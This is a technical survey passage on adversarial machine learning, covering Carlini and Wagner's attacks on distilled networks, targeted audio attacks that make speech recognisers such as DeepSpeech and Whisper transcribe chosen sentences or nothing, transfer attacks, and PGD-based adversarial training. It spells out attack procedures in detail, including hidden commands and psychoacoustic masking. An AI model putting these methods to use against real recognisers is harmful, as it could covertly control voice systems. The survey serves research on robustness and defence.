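Carlini and Wagner's attack improved on earlier methods by much less in the ℓ∞ norm. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.013 for their attack and 0.014 for the basic iterative method, which was about ten times as fast. For the easiest target, the basic iterative method did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092, although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as never worse than earlier ones.

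A much larger comparison, *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), points the same way. It ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, and scored each by how close it came to the smallest perturbations that any of the attacks had found. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, the basic iterative method scored 94.6%, Carlini and Wagner's attack 62.5% and DeepFool 46.8%. The limit puts Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage, because it normally takes 10,000 steps for each value of c, but newer attacks lead in the ℓ2 norm too. The objective has lasted better than the rest of the attack. Cinà and colleagues list the difference between logits among the three losses that most attacks now use, and another of the three is a rescaled version of it.

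### Attacks on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with random target labels. All three versions of the attack succeeded every time. The table compares the average perturbations with those for undefended networks.

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
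| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the attack needed perturbations about 80% larger in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Even so, an ℓ∞ change of 0.023, only six brightness levels, was enough to produce any label the attacker chose.

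As Carlini and Wagner raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the saliency-map attack soon began to fail, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average perturbation that the new ℓ2 attack needed did not grow, and its correlation with temperature was −0.05. A higher temperature made adversarial examples harder for the old attack to find without moving them further from the original images.

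The second way past the defence is to transfer adversarial examples from an undefended network, which doesn't require the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial digits on one network and tested them on another. An image that only just crosses the first network's boundary may not cross the second's, so they raised κ to get more confident mistakes. Between two undefended networks trained on different halves of MNIST, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Distilling the second network made transfer somewhat harder, but the rate still reached 100% at κ = 40.

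### How much a failed attack proves

Papernot and colleagues had not expected an arms race over distillation. They believed that existing attacks were close to optimal against any model, and they did not see how an attacker could exploit knowing about the defence. The failure of a near-optimal attack would be good evidence that no small adversarial perturbation exists, but the saliency-map attack is a greedy search that may miss adversarial examples even on an ordinary network. Attackers could also exploit knowing about the defence, by dividing the logits by the temperature. Papernot and colleagues had, however, written that the defence might be vulnerable to other attacks, including L-BFGS and FGSM.

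Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already warned that weak attacks give misleading measurements. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM measurements exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first round of training.

In their first paper on distillation, Carlini and Wagner concluded that stopping known attacks is not enough. Nobody can test a defence against every future attack, so they asked designers to find out why an attack fails and whether a small change would make it work again. In their second paper, they added two tests. A designer should attack the defended model directly with a strong attack and check that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model do not transfer to it. The transfer test can expose a defence that masks gradients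 so thoroughly that every direct attack fails. Distillation would have failed either test, and a defence that passes both may still fall to a better attack.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and attributed this to gradient masking and transfer. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The first network classifies each training image several times with random units switched off, and the more its predictions vary, the more weight the soft label gives to the extra class. On MNIST, the only dataset they tried, attacks transferred from substitute models, defended or not, worked about as well as direct attacks, which suggests the new version does not depend on masked gradients. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, and Carlini and Wagner's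 attack still succeeded with some settings.

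## Speech recognisers made to transcribe a chosen sentence

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a speech recogniser produces a whole sentence. By 2017 researchers could make a recogniser get words wrong by slightly altering a recording, but they could make it transcribe a sentence of their choice only if that sentence sounded much like the original. Early in 2018 Carlini and Wagner removed this limit by adapting their attack on image classifiers.

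### From waveform to text

A digital recording of speech is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, first cuts the list into 50 frames per second and calculates how much energy each frame contains at different frequencies. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one frame to the next, then gives every frame a probability for each of 28 symbols: the letters a to z, the space and a blank.

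One second of sound has 28⁵⁰ possible sequences of symbols, or about 10⁷², so the network cannot compute a logit for every transcript as a classifier does for every class. The attacker also does not know in advance which frame should carry which letter. To produce the word "open", the attacker could put the "o" in the third frame or the tenth, and stretch it over one frame or five.

The same problem arises in training, because people label recordings with sentences and do not mark where each letter begins. DeepSpeech's designers used the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss to deal with it. CTC turns a sequence of symbols into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the sequence a a b – – b becomes "abb". Every sequence that produces a phrase is an alignment of that phrase. The CTC loss for a phrase is minus the logarithm of the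 total probability of all its alignments.

Suppose a recording has only three frames, and the network gives them these probabilities:

| Frame | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "ab":

- a a b: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- a b b: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126
- – a b: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063
- a – b: 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168
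- a b –: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036

Their total is 0.519, so the loss for "ab" is −ln 0.519, or 0.66. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes their total by reusing partial sums.

The recogniser still has to choose one transcript. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame, here a – b, and so outputs "ab". Beam search compares many alignments and picks the most likely phrase overall.

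Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) had attacked a similar recogniser in *Houdini*. They objected that the CTC loss only loosely tracks the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Their loss multiplies the errors in the transcript by a smooth measure of the network's confidence. With their smallest perturbations, it caused 2.3 times as many word errors as the CTC loss. About 100 listeners could tell the altered recordings from the originals only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

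The researchers had less success when they tried to choose the transcript. When the target sounded unlike the original, the recogniser made mistakes but did not produce the target. Even a similar-sounding target came out garbled. For a recording about Saint Francis Xavier, they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia".

### Any sentence from any recording

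Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, assumed that the attacker has the recogniser's weights and can feed it a sound file directly. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly.

They measured a perturbation by its loudest sample, compared with the loudest sample of the recording:

dB(δ relative to x) = 20 · log₁₀(largest |δᵢ| / largest |xᵢ|).

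The scale is logarithmic, and more negative numbers mean quieter perturbations. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak amplitude is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. The measure is the ℓ∞ norm adjusted for how loud the recording is.

The optimisation closely follows their attack on images, with the CTC loss for the target sentence t in place of the difference between logits:

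minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with the perturbation no louder than τ.

They lower τ step by step, much as they did in their ℓ∞ attack on images. The gradient has to pass back through both the recurrent network and the frequency analysis that precedes it, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings, and chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each. The attack succeeded for every pair. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, about a thirty-fifth of the recording's peak, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. For 95% of the pairs, the perturbation was between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra character in the target transcript raised the perturbation by about 0.1 dB.

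Minimising the CTC loss makes the perturbation larger than necessary, as minimising cross-entropy does in attacks on images. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but the loss also falls when the probability of the "A" rises further. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the attack once with the CTC loss, kept the alignment it found, and ran it again with the loss from their image attack, applied to each frame separately. They also gave each frame its own weight, since some characters are harder to produce than others. The mean perturbation fell to −38 dB, less than half the earlier amplitude. But the refined examples worked reliably only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript often resembled the target without matching it.

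The attack can also start from audio without speech. DeepSpeech transcribed five-second clips of classical music as chosen sentences after perturbations averaging −20 dB, although the search took up to four times as many steps. Carlini and Wagner could also make it output 50 characters per second, its maximum, with perturbations of −18 dB. Silence was the easiest target. Perturbations below −45 dB were enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing when a person was speaking. They think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack, since the attacker can silence the sounds that do not fit the target sentence and keep those that do.

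A little random noise, too weak to affect ordinary recordings, removed the chosen transcript from all these examples. Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation to make examples that withstood such noise, but the perturbations were about 10 dB louder than the originals. Examples that survived MP3 compression needed perturbations about 15 dB louder than the originals. None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker.

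### Where a single step fails

Carlini and Wagner also tried FGSM. For one recording, they plotted the CTC loss for the target sentence along two straight lines, one in the FGSM direction and the other towards an adversarial example that the iterative attack had found. The loss at first fell faster in the FGSM direction, but it soon levelled off. Along the other line it kept falling, and the transcript matched the target sentence once the loss was below 10. One step of FGSM could make the recogniser get words wrong, but the iterative attack did this with less distortion.

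They concluded that linearity does not hold for audio, and attributed this to the frequency analysis and the recurrent network's many steps. The plot supports them over the distance an attacker must cover to reach a chosen sentence. Close to the original recording, however, the gradient predicted the loss well enough to cause errors, so a linear account of untargeted attacks on speech may still be roughly right. That account cannot explain why such a small change to a recording can make the recogniser output any chosen sentence.

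The experiment is weaker evidence that sound differs from images in this respect, because a single gradient step rarely makes an ImageNet classifier output a chosen label either.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

People can often hear a perturbation of −31 dB. How noticeable a sound is depends on its frequency and on what else is playing, and a decibel figure based on the loudest sample accounts for neither. A loud tone makes quieter tones at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 encoders use masking to shrink files. They calculate how loud a sound must be at each moment and in each frequency band for a listener to notice it, then discard detail below that threshold. An attacker can use the same thresholds to find where added sound would go unnoticed.

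Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the MP3 hearing thresholds to attack Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. When they fed the audio files directly to Kaldi, it produced their chosen transcript in up to 98% of cases. Listeners who transcribed the audio wrote down only the original words.

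Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked a newer kind of recogniser. Lingvo generates its transcript piece by piece, using the recording and the pieces so far, so the attacker can use ordinary cross-entropy instead of the CTC loss. Their search has two stages, because they found it hard to fool the network and push a large perturbation below the masking threshold at the same time:

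1. Find a perturbation that produces the target sentence, and gradually tighten a limit on its largest sample. This is much like Carlini and Wagner's attack.
2. Drop that limit and add a penalty to the loss. At each frequency, the penalty is the amount by which the perturbation's power exceeds the masking threshold, or zero if it does not. Raise the weight of the penalty while the attack keeps working, and lower it when the attack fails.

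The perturbation's peak amplitude may end up higher than before, provided that louder speech masks it. The attack succeeded on all 1,000 audiobook recordings tested, each with a different target sentence of about the same length. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 listeners online and excluded three who failed the control questions. Listeners used headphones and could replay each clip. Each did one of three tasks: saying whether a single clip contained any noise, picking the more natural of two clips, or judging whether two clips were identical.

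| | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener hears noise in the clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Listener prefers the unaltered clip to this one | not applicable | 82% | 66% |
| Listener judges it identical to the unaltered clip | 85% | 24% | 76% |

When listeners heard only one clip, the difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. This comparison matters most because in practice a victim would hear only the altered clip. But listeners who heard both versions preferred the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word.

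### Simulated and real rooms

An attack played through a loudspeaker also has to work despite echoes, because walls reflect delayed, weaker copies of the sound. Qin and colleagues simulated these echoes for rooms of random size and layout. They optimised each perturbation over 1,000 rooms, as in expectation over transformation, and tested it in 100 others. Neither Carlini and Wagner's examples nor the masked ones from the previous experiment ever worked in the test rooms. The new perturbations produced the exact target sentence about 63% of the time, but every listener heard noise in them.

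Qin and colleagues then tried to push these perturbations below the masking threshold, and managed it for 81% of the examples while the attack still partly worked. The success rate dropped to about 50%, and 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 6% for clean clips. The researchers also acknowledge that their examples did not fully work when played in a real room.

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) produced several examples that worked on real equipment at least half the time, both through a loudspeaker and over the radio. A radio broadcast could reach many devices at once. As Qin and colleagues point out, the targets were phrases of two or three words, and one of the perturbations was louder than the original recording.

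A small experiment suggests that it is still hard to make an attack both reliable and hard to notice. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, attacked wav2vec 2.0, a network trained first on unlabelled speech and then on transcribed speech. He optimised the sound over more than 700 simulated rooms, played it through a portable speaker and recorded it with a laptop. The best version produced the exact target in 4 of 10 playbacks, but he still heard the perturbation as noise. The attack never worked when he optimised the sound without the simulated rooms.

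Adding a masking penalty raised the success rate of Protopopov's attack from 0 to 40%, which surprised him. The gain may have come mostly from longer optimisation rather than from masking. His program increased the penalty only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so it optimised the masked version for 11.5 hours instead of one.

### Whisper

Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and released in 2022, copes unusually well with background noise. Olivier and Raj (2022) found in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that this tolerance of noise did not protect it from gradient attacks. They measured perturbations by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the total energy of the speech with that of the perturbation. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 35 dB the speech has about 3,000 times as much energy.

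With random noise at 0 dB, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate of 33%, compared with 89% for SpeechBrain, a model of similar design trained on far less data. But an untargeted attack at 35 dB raised the largest Whisper model's error rate from 1.6% to 45%, so the perturbation caused more errors than random noise with thousands of times its energy. A smaller Whisper model, closer in size to SpeechBrain, had almost the same error rate as SpeechBrain under this attack, about 75%. Training on more varied recordings evidently helps much more against random noise than against adversarial noise.

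Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe a fixed command to open a website. Their modified version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 53 to 100% of recordings, depending on the model, and multilingual models were harder to fool than English-only ones. They tested only 17 recordings, so each one accounts for about six percentage points. They say they required a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB but report averages of 29.5 and 26.6 dB for the two largest models, which suggests that some successes were noisier than they allowed.

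A version of the silence attack also works on Whisper, which outputs a special marker when a transcript is finished. Raina and colleagues showed in 2024 that a short burst of sound before the speech can trigger this marker immediately. The same burst works on many recordings. Wong and Shen tested this on two of the smaller English models in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025). They got empty transcripts for 93% and 94% of clips, but a burst made for one model never silenced the other.

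### Transfer to other recognisers

Cisse and colleagues had reported transfer in 2017. They played a few altered clips to a phone running Google Voice, which transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". But *SoK* (2020), a review of attacks on speech systems, notes that few researchers had tested whether gradient-based audio examples transfer, and that those who had were largely unsuccessful. Image examples transferred much more readily.

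By 2026 the results depended strongly on how closely the two recognisers were related. Companies often take a public model such as Whisper and train it further on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) did this with four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacked the further-trained models using only the public versions. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, so keeping the new weights secret offered little protection. Their defence, which mainly consisted of training the private model to resist perturbations made for the public one, cut the rate to 27.8%. Attackers who knew the defence and trained a substitute in the same way raised the rate to between 37 and 49% in Polish and Portuguese.

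Perturbations transfer less well between less closely related models. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, built a program to disrupt the transcription of live speech. It uses a language model to predict the next words from a second or more of speech, then generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. Assuming no delay, the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2% to as much as 36%. With a delay of half a second or a second, closer to the 0.6 seconds the program takes, the rate was 11 to 21%. The same perturbations raised the error rate of HuBERT, a similar network, to at most 19% and hardly affected Whisper.

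Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper resists because it analyses frequencies before its network processes the sound, was trained on far more transcribed speech, and can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one. Attacks can still transfer in the opposite direction. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small Whisper model to make adversarial speech, which wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT transcribed with word error rates of about 40%. They altered a neural network's internal representation of the speech, rather than the waveform itself, and used a second network to turn it back into sound. People transcribing the result got only 5.5% of the words wrong. Because the method rebuilds the entire recording, its strength is hard to compare with that of attacks limited to a small added signal.

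Another way to improve transfer is to attack several models at once, as Liu and colleagues did with images. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) optimised one perturbation against several networks that turn speech into an internal representation, with a masking penalty to keep it quiet. They report strong transfer to recognisers they had not used, including commercial ones. They also split the attack into a direction shared by the networks' gradients and a remainder. On HuBERT, the shared direction alone gave a word error rate of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the remainder. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. These results support the idea that transfer comes from a common component of the gradients, although HuBERT was one of the networks they optimised against.

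*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents such attacks as a way for people to keep their private speech from being transcribed automatically. Its perturbations disrupted all four commercial services tested, while three rival methods worked well on only some of them.

All these transfer experiments used untargeted attacks, which aim only to cause errors. Xie and colleagues cite 2022 research that found targeted attacks are unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. The strongest recent loudspeaker result was also untargeted. Liao and colleagues played 100 altered utterances from three speakers indoors and recorded them with smartphones. The word error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered speech played the same way.

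## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained small networks on FGSM examples of handwritten digits. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried adversarial training on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained the Inception v3 classifier on 50 machines and replaced half the images in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew a new budget for each image, from 0 to 16 brightness levels, because a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget.

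When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network classified 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8 correctly, compared with only 76.6% of clean images. They call the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on the label, and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In the earlier two-pixel model, FGSM darkens the first pixel and brightens the second if the correct class is A, and does the opposite if it is B, so a network can identify the class by detecting which change was made.

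Label leaking disappeared when the researchers switched to a single step towards the least likely label, which doesn't require knowing the correct label. With a budget of 16, the trained network classified 73.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. But the iterative version of the same attack cut its accuracy to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. Training on iterative examples did not help either, and the researchers suggested that resisting iterative attacks might require much larger networks. They also retested the digit classifier from 2014 and found label leaking on 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the errors the attack caused.

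### A minimum over a maximum

A group at MIT got training on iterative examples to work the following year. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a formula for what a robust model should achieve:

choose θ to minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of
[ the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ within the budget ].

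The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives the maximum loss inside the brackets, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to minimise the resulting loss. If this maximum is small enough for some image, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. Earlier defences had aimed to stop particular attacks.

FGSM training replaces the inner maximum in the formula with the loss after one step. If that loss is well below the maximum, training can reduce it while leaving the loss high elsewhere within the budget. A closer estimate is hard to guarantee because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, and no known method reliably finds the highest.

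### Two steps of the attack

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) With an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the resulting image, and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
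3. Project the result back into the budget. Any change larger than ε becomes ε, any change below −ε becomes −ε, and any pixel outside the valid range returns to the edge of that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Optionally, start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

Without the random start, projected gradient descent is the basic iterative method. Projecting means moving to the nearest permitted point. With an ℓ2 budget, that means scaling any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

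On a linear model PGD has no advantage, because FGSM already finds the worst perturbation. Suppose instead that a two-pixel classifier's logit is curved in the first pixel. Written in terms of the changes to the two pixels, it is

z = 0.7 − 40δ₁ + 800δ₁² − 8δ₂.

The classifier answers A when z is positive, and A is correct, so the attacker wants to lower z. The budget is 0.05. At the original image the derivatives of z are −40 and −8, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.05. That gives z = 0.7 − 2 + 2 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the answer is still A. The first pixel's contribution to z is lowest at δ₁ = 0.025, and the step went past that point, so the contribution rose back to zero.

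PGD might start at the random point (−0.01, 0.03), where z is 0.94. With α = 0.015, the first two steps are:

- **Step 1.** The derivatives are −56 and −8, so both pixels go up by 0.015, to (0.005, 0.045). Both changes are within the budget, and the projection does nothing. The logit falls to 0.16.
- **Step 2.** The derivatives are now −32 and −8, and both pixels go up again, to (0.02, 0.06). The second change is over the budget, so the projection cuts it to 0.05. At (0.02, 0.05) the logit is 0.7 − 0.8 + 0.32 − 0.4 = −0.18, and the classifier answers B.

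### 100,000 random starts

PGD can still get stuck at a local maximum. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, without outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the adversarially trained ones had much lower losses.

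The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. The loss seems to have many separate maxima of nearly equal height, so it hardly matters which one the attack finds.

From this the researchers conjectured that PGD is close to the best first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand all other first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system is considered secure if no attacker can break it in a realistic amount of computing time. A much higher maximum of the loss might exist, but if gradients do not lead to it, an attacker is unlikely to find it.

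The evidence is narrower than the conjecture because all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and loss function, so they provide little evidence about attacks that use another loss. Restarts can also matter, since similar losses can fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. In the group's own MNIST results, one run of 40 steps left the defended network with 93.2% accuracy, while 20 runs of 100 steps reduced it to 89.3%.

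The conjecture has held up well, at least for the group's CIFAR-10 network. Mądry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 45.8%, and the public ranking RobustBench lists 44.04% for their model under AutoAttack, which other researchers designed years later.

### Danskin's theorem

Training also needs the derivative of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives this derivative when there is exactly one worst perturbation. The derivative equals the ordinary derivative of the loss with that perturbation held fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The trainer can therefore run the attack, treat the attacked images as normal training data and update the weights as usual.

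For example, let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 2, the worst δ is 1. With δ fixed at 1, the derivative of θδ with respect to θ is 1, which equals the slope of |θ| at θ = 2.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a loss whose derivatives with respect to the weights are continuous, but common network units have kinks. The researchers argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true maximum, whereas PGD finds a local one. They respond that the theorem still applies if the attacker is confined to a region where the local maximum is the highest point. Each update therefore makes progress against the perturbation that PGD found, but is not guaranteed to improve the worst case.

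The paper's appendix also claims that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the derivative at any one of them, if nonzero, still gives a direction that reduces the maximum loss. The example above contradicts this. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, and the derivative at δ = 1 is 1, so the claim implies that lowering θ reduces |θ|, which is already at its minimum. Exact ties may be rare in practice, but the restarts showed that near-ties are common.

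The case for the method is therefore mostly experimental. During training, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily for both datasets. That alone would not be convincing, because FGSM training also lowers the loss on FGSM examples. The stronger evidence is that the PGD-trained networks also resisted attacks that were not used in training.

### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3. The undefended network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits but only 6.4% of digits altered by FGSM. The defended network's accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under the strongest version of PGD. Its accuracy was about 94% against a PGD attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss, and more than 95% against examples transferred from other networks.

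The network's first layer had 32 filters but used only three of them, each with a single nonzero weight, so they simply compared each pixel with a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. A change of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 and lower a white one to 0.7, but a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholds cannot fully explain the trained network's robustness. Still, they suggest that success on MNIST is weak evidence of robustness on photographs, whose pixels take the full range of values between 0 and 1.

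On CIFAR-10, the group trained with seven steps of PGD and a budget of eight brightness levels. They compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives each network's accuracy after each kind of training, and the last column shows accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

| Network | Trained on | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
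| Standard | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, as happened with label leaking on ImageNet, but PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. The PGD-trained networks were less accurate under FGSM, but they kept most of that accuracy under PGD.

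PGD training protected the wide network much better against transfer attacks, made without access to its weights, than against direct attacks. The network's accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples made on a separately trained copy. On examples from an undefended copy, it was 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images.

Larger networks did better under PGD training, though on CIFAR-10 the main benefit was a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images. That loss was 13 percentage points for the standard network and 8 for the wide one, while their robust accuracies differed by only 2 points. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every digit the same label. Mądry and colleagues explain that an ordinary classifier has to separate points, while a robust one has to separate the boxes of permitted perturbations around them, which can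 require a much more complicated boundary. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their networks were too small, though they were also working with far more classes.

### One-step training returns, and collapses

PGD training is slow because the attack needs a forward and backward pass through the network at every step for every image. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original CIFAR-10 procedure at almost 83 hours on a single graphics card. They then reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes by going back to FGSM and starting it, as PGD does, from a random perturbation within the budget.

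The table compares several versions on CIFAR-10. All used the same network and general techniques for faster training, and the researchers tested each version with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
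| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Under the same conditions, PGD training was more than four points better than one-step training. Wong and colleagues' conclusion that one-step training is as effective holds only against the 2017 figure of 45.8%. Most of the reduction in training time, from 83 hours to 69 minutes, came from the smaller network and general techniques unrelated to the attack.

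The two zeros in the table come from a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, but then, within a couple of passes through the data, accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM keeps improving. Wong and colleagues suspect the cause is a lack of variety in the training examples. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by exactly ε or −ε, or not at all, so the network may learn to resist only those values. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, it tended to find perturbations of intermediate size. The curved logit in the example above is likewise safe at 0 and at 0.05 but not in between.

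A remedy that takes little compute is to test a single batch of training images with a few steps of PGD after each pass, and to stop training if accuracy on that batch collapses. This preserved some robustness in the first version in the table, which reached 38.86% robust accuracy but only 71% clean accuracy.

The random start was only a partial solution. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that with a budget of 16/255, one-step training from a random start gave a robust accuracy of 22.24%, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. The paper attributes the benefit of the random start to smaller perturbations rather than to variety. A step from a random point often runs into the edge of the budget or undoes part of the random change, so the total perturbation is shorter on average than with plain FGSM, and the gradient predicts the loss better over a shorter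 distance. On this account, one-step training works as long as the loss is nearly linear across the budget, which also explains why it works less well with larger budgets.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel reports that Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent rather than a result of poor training. A simple example shows how they could be right. Suppose that an object's coarse shape predicts its class 95% of the time and that no perturbation within the budget can alter it. Faint textures predict the class 99% of the time, but an attacker can reverse them. A classifier would be most accurate on ordinary images if it relied on the textures, but to be most robust it would have to ignore them and lose four percentage points of accuracy.

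If there is a conflict, a trainer may want to control it. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, separates the two aims. It minimises

loss(θ, x, y) + β · (the largest difference, over δ within the budget, between the model's predictions for x and for x + δ).

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards answers that stay the same under attack. A larger β gives more weight to robustness. In RobustBench, TRADES has 53.08% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 44.04% and 87.14% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, although TRADES was tested with a very slightly smaller perturbation budget.

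Bunzel's survey shows that the amount of accuracy lost depends heavily on the task. Robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 3.5 points. About half of the comparisons use a similar design because nobody had published the undefended accuracy of the exact one. When Bunzel left these out, the gap on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 points.

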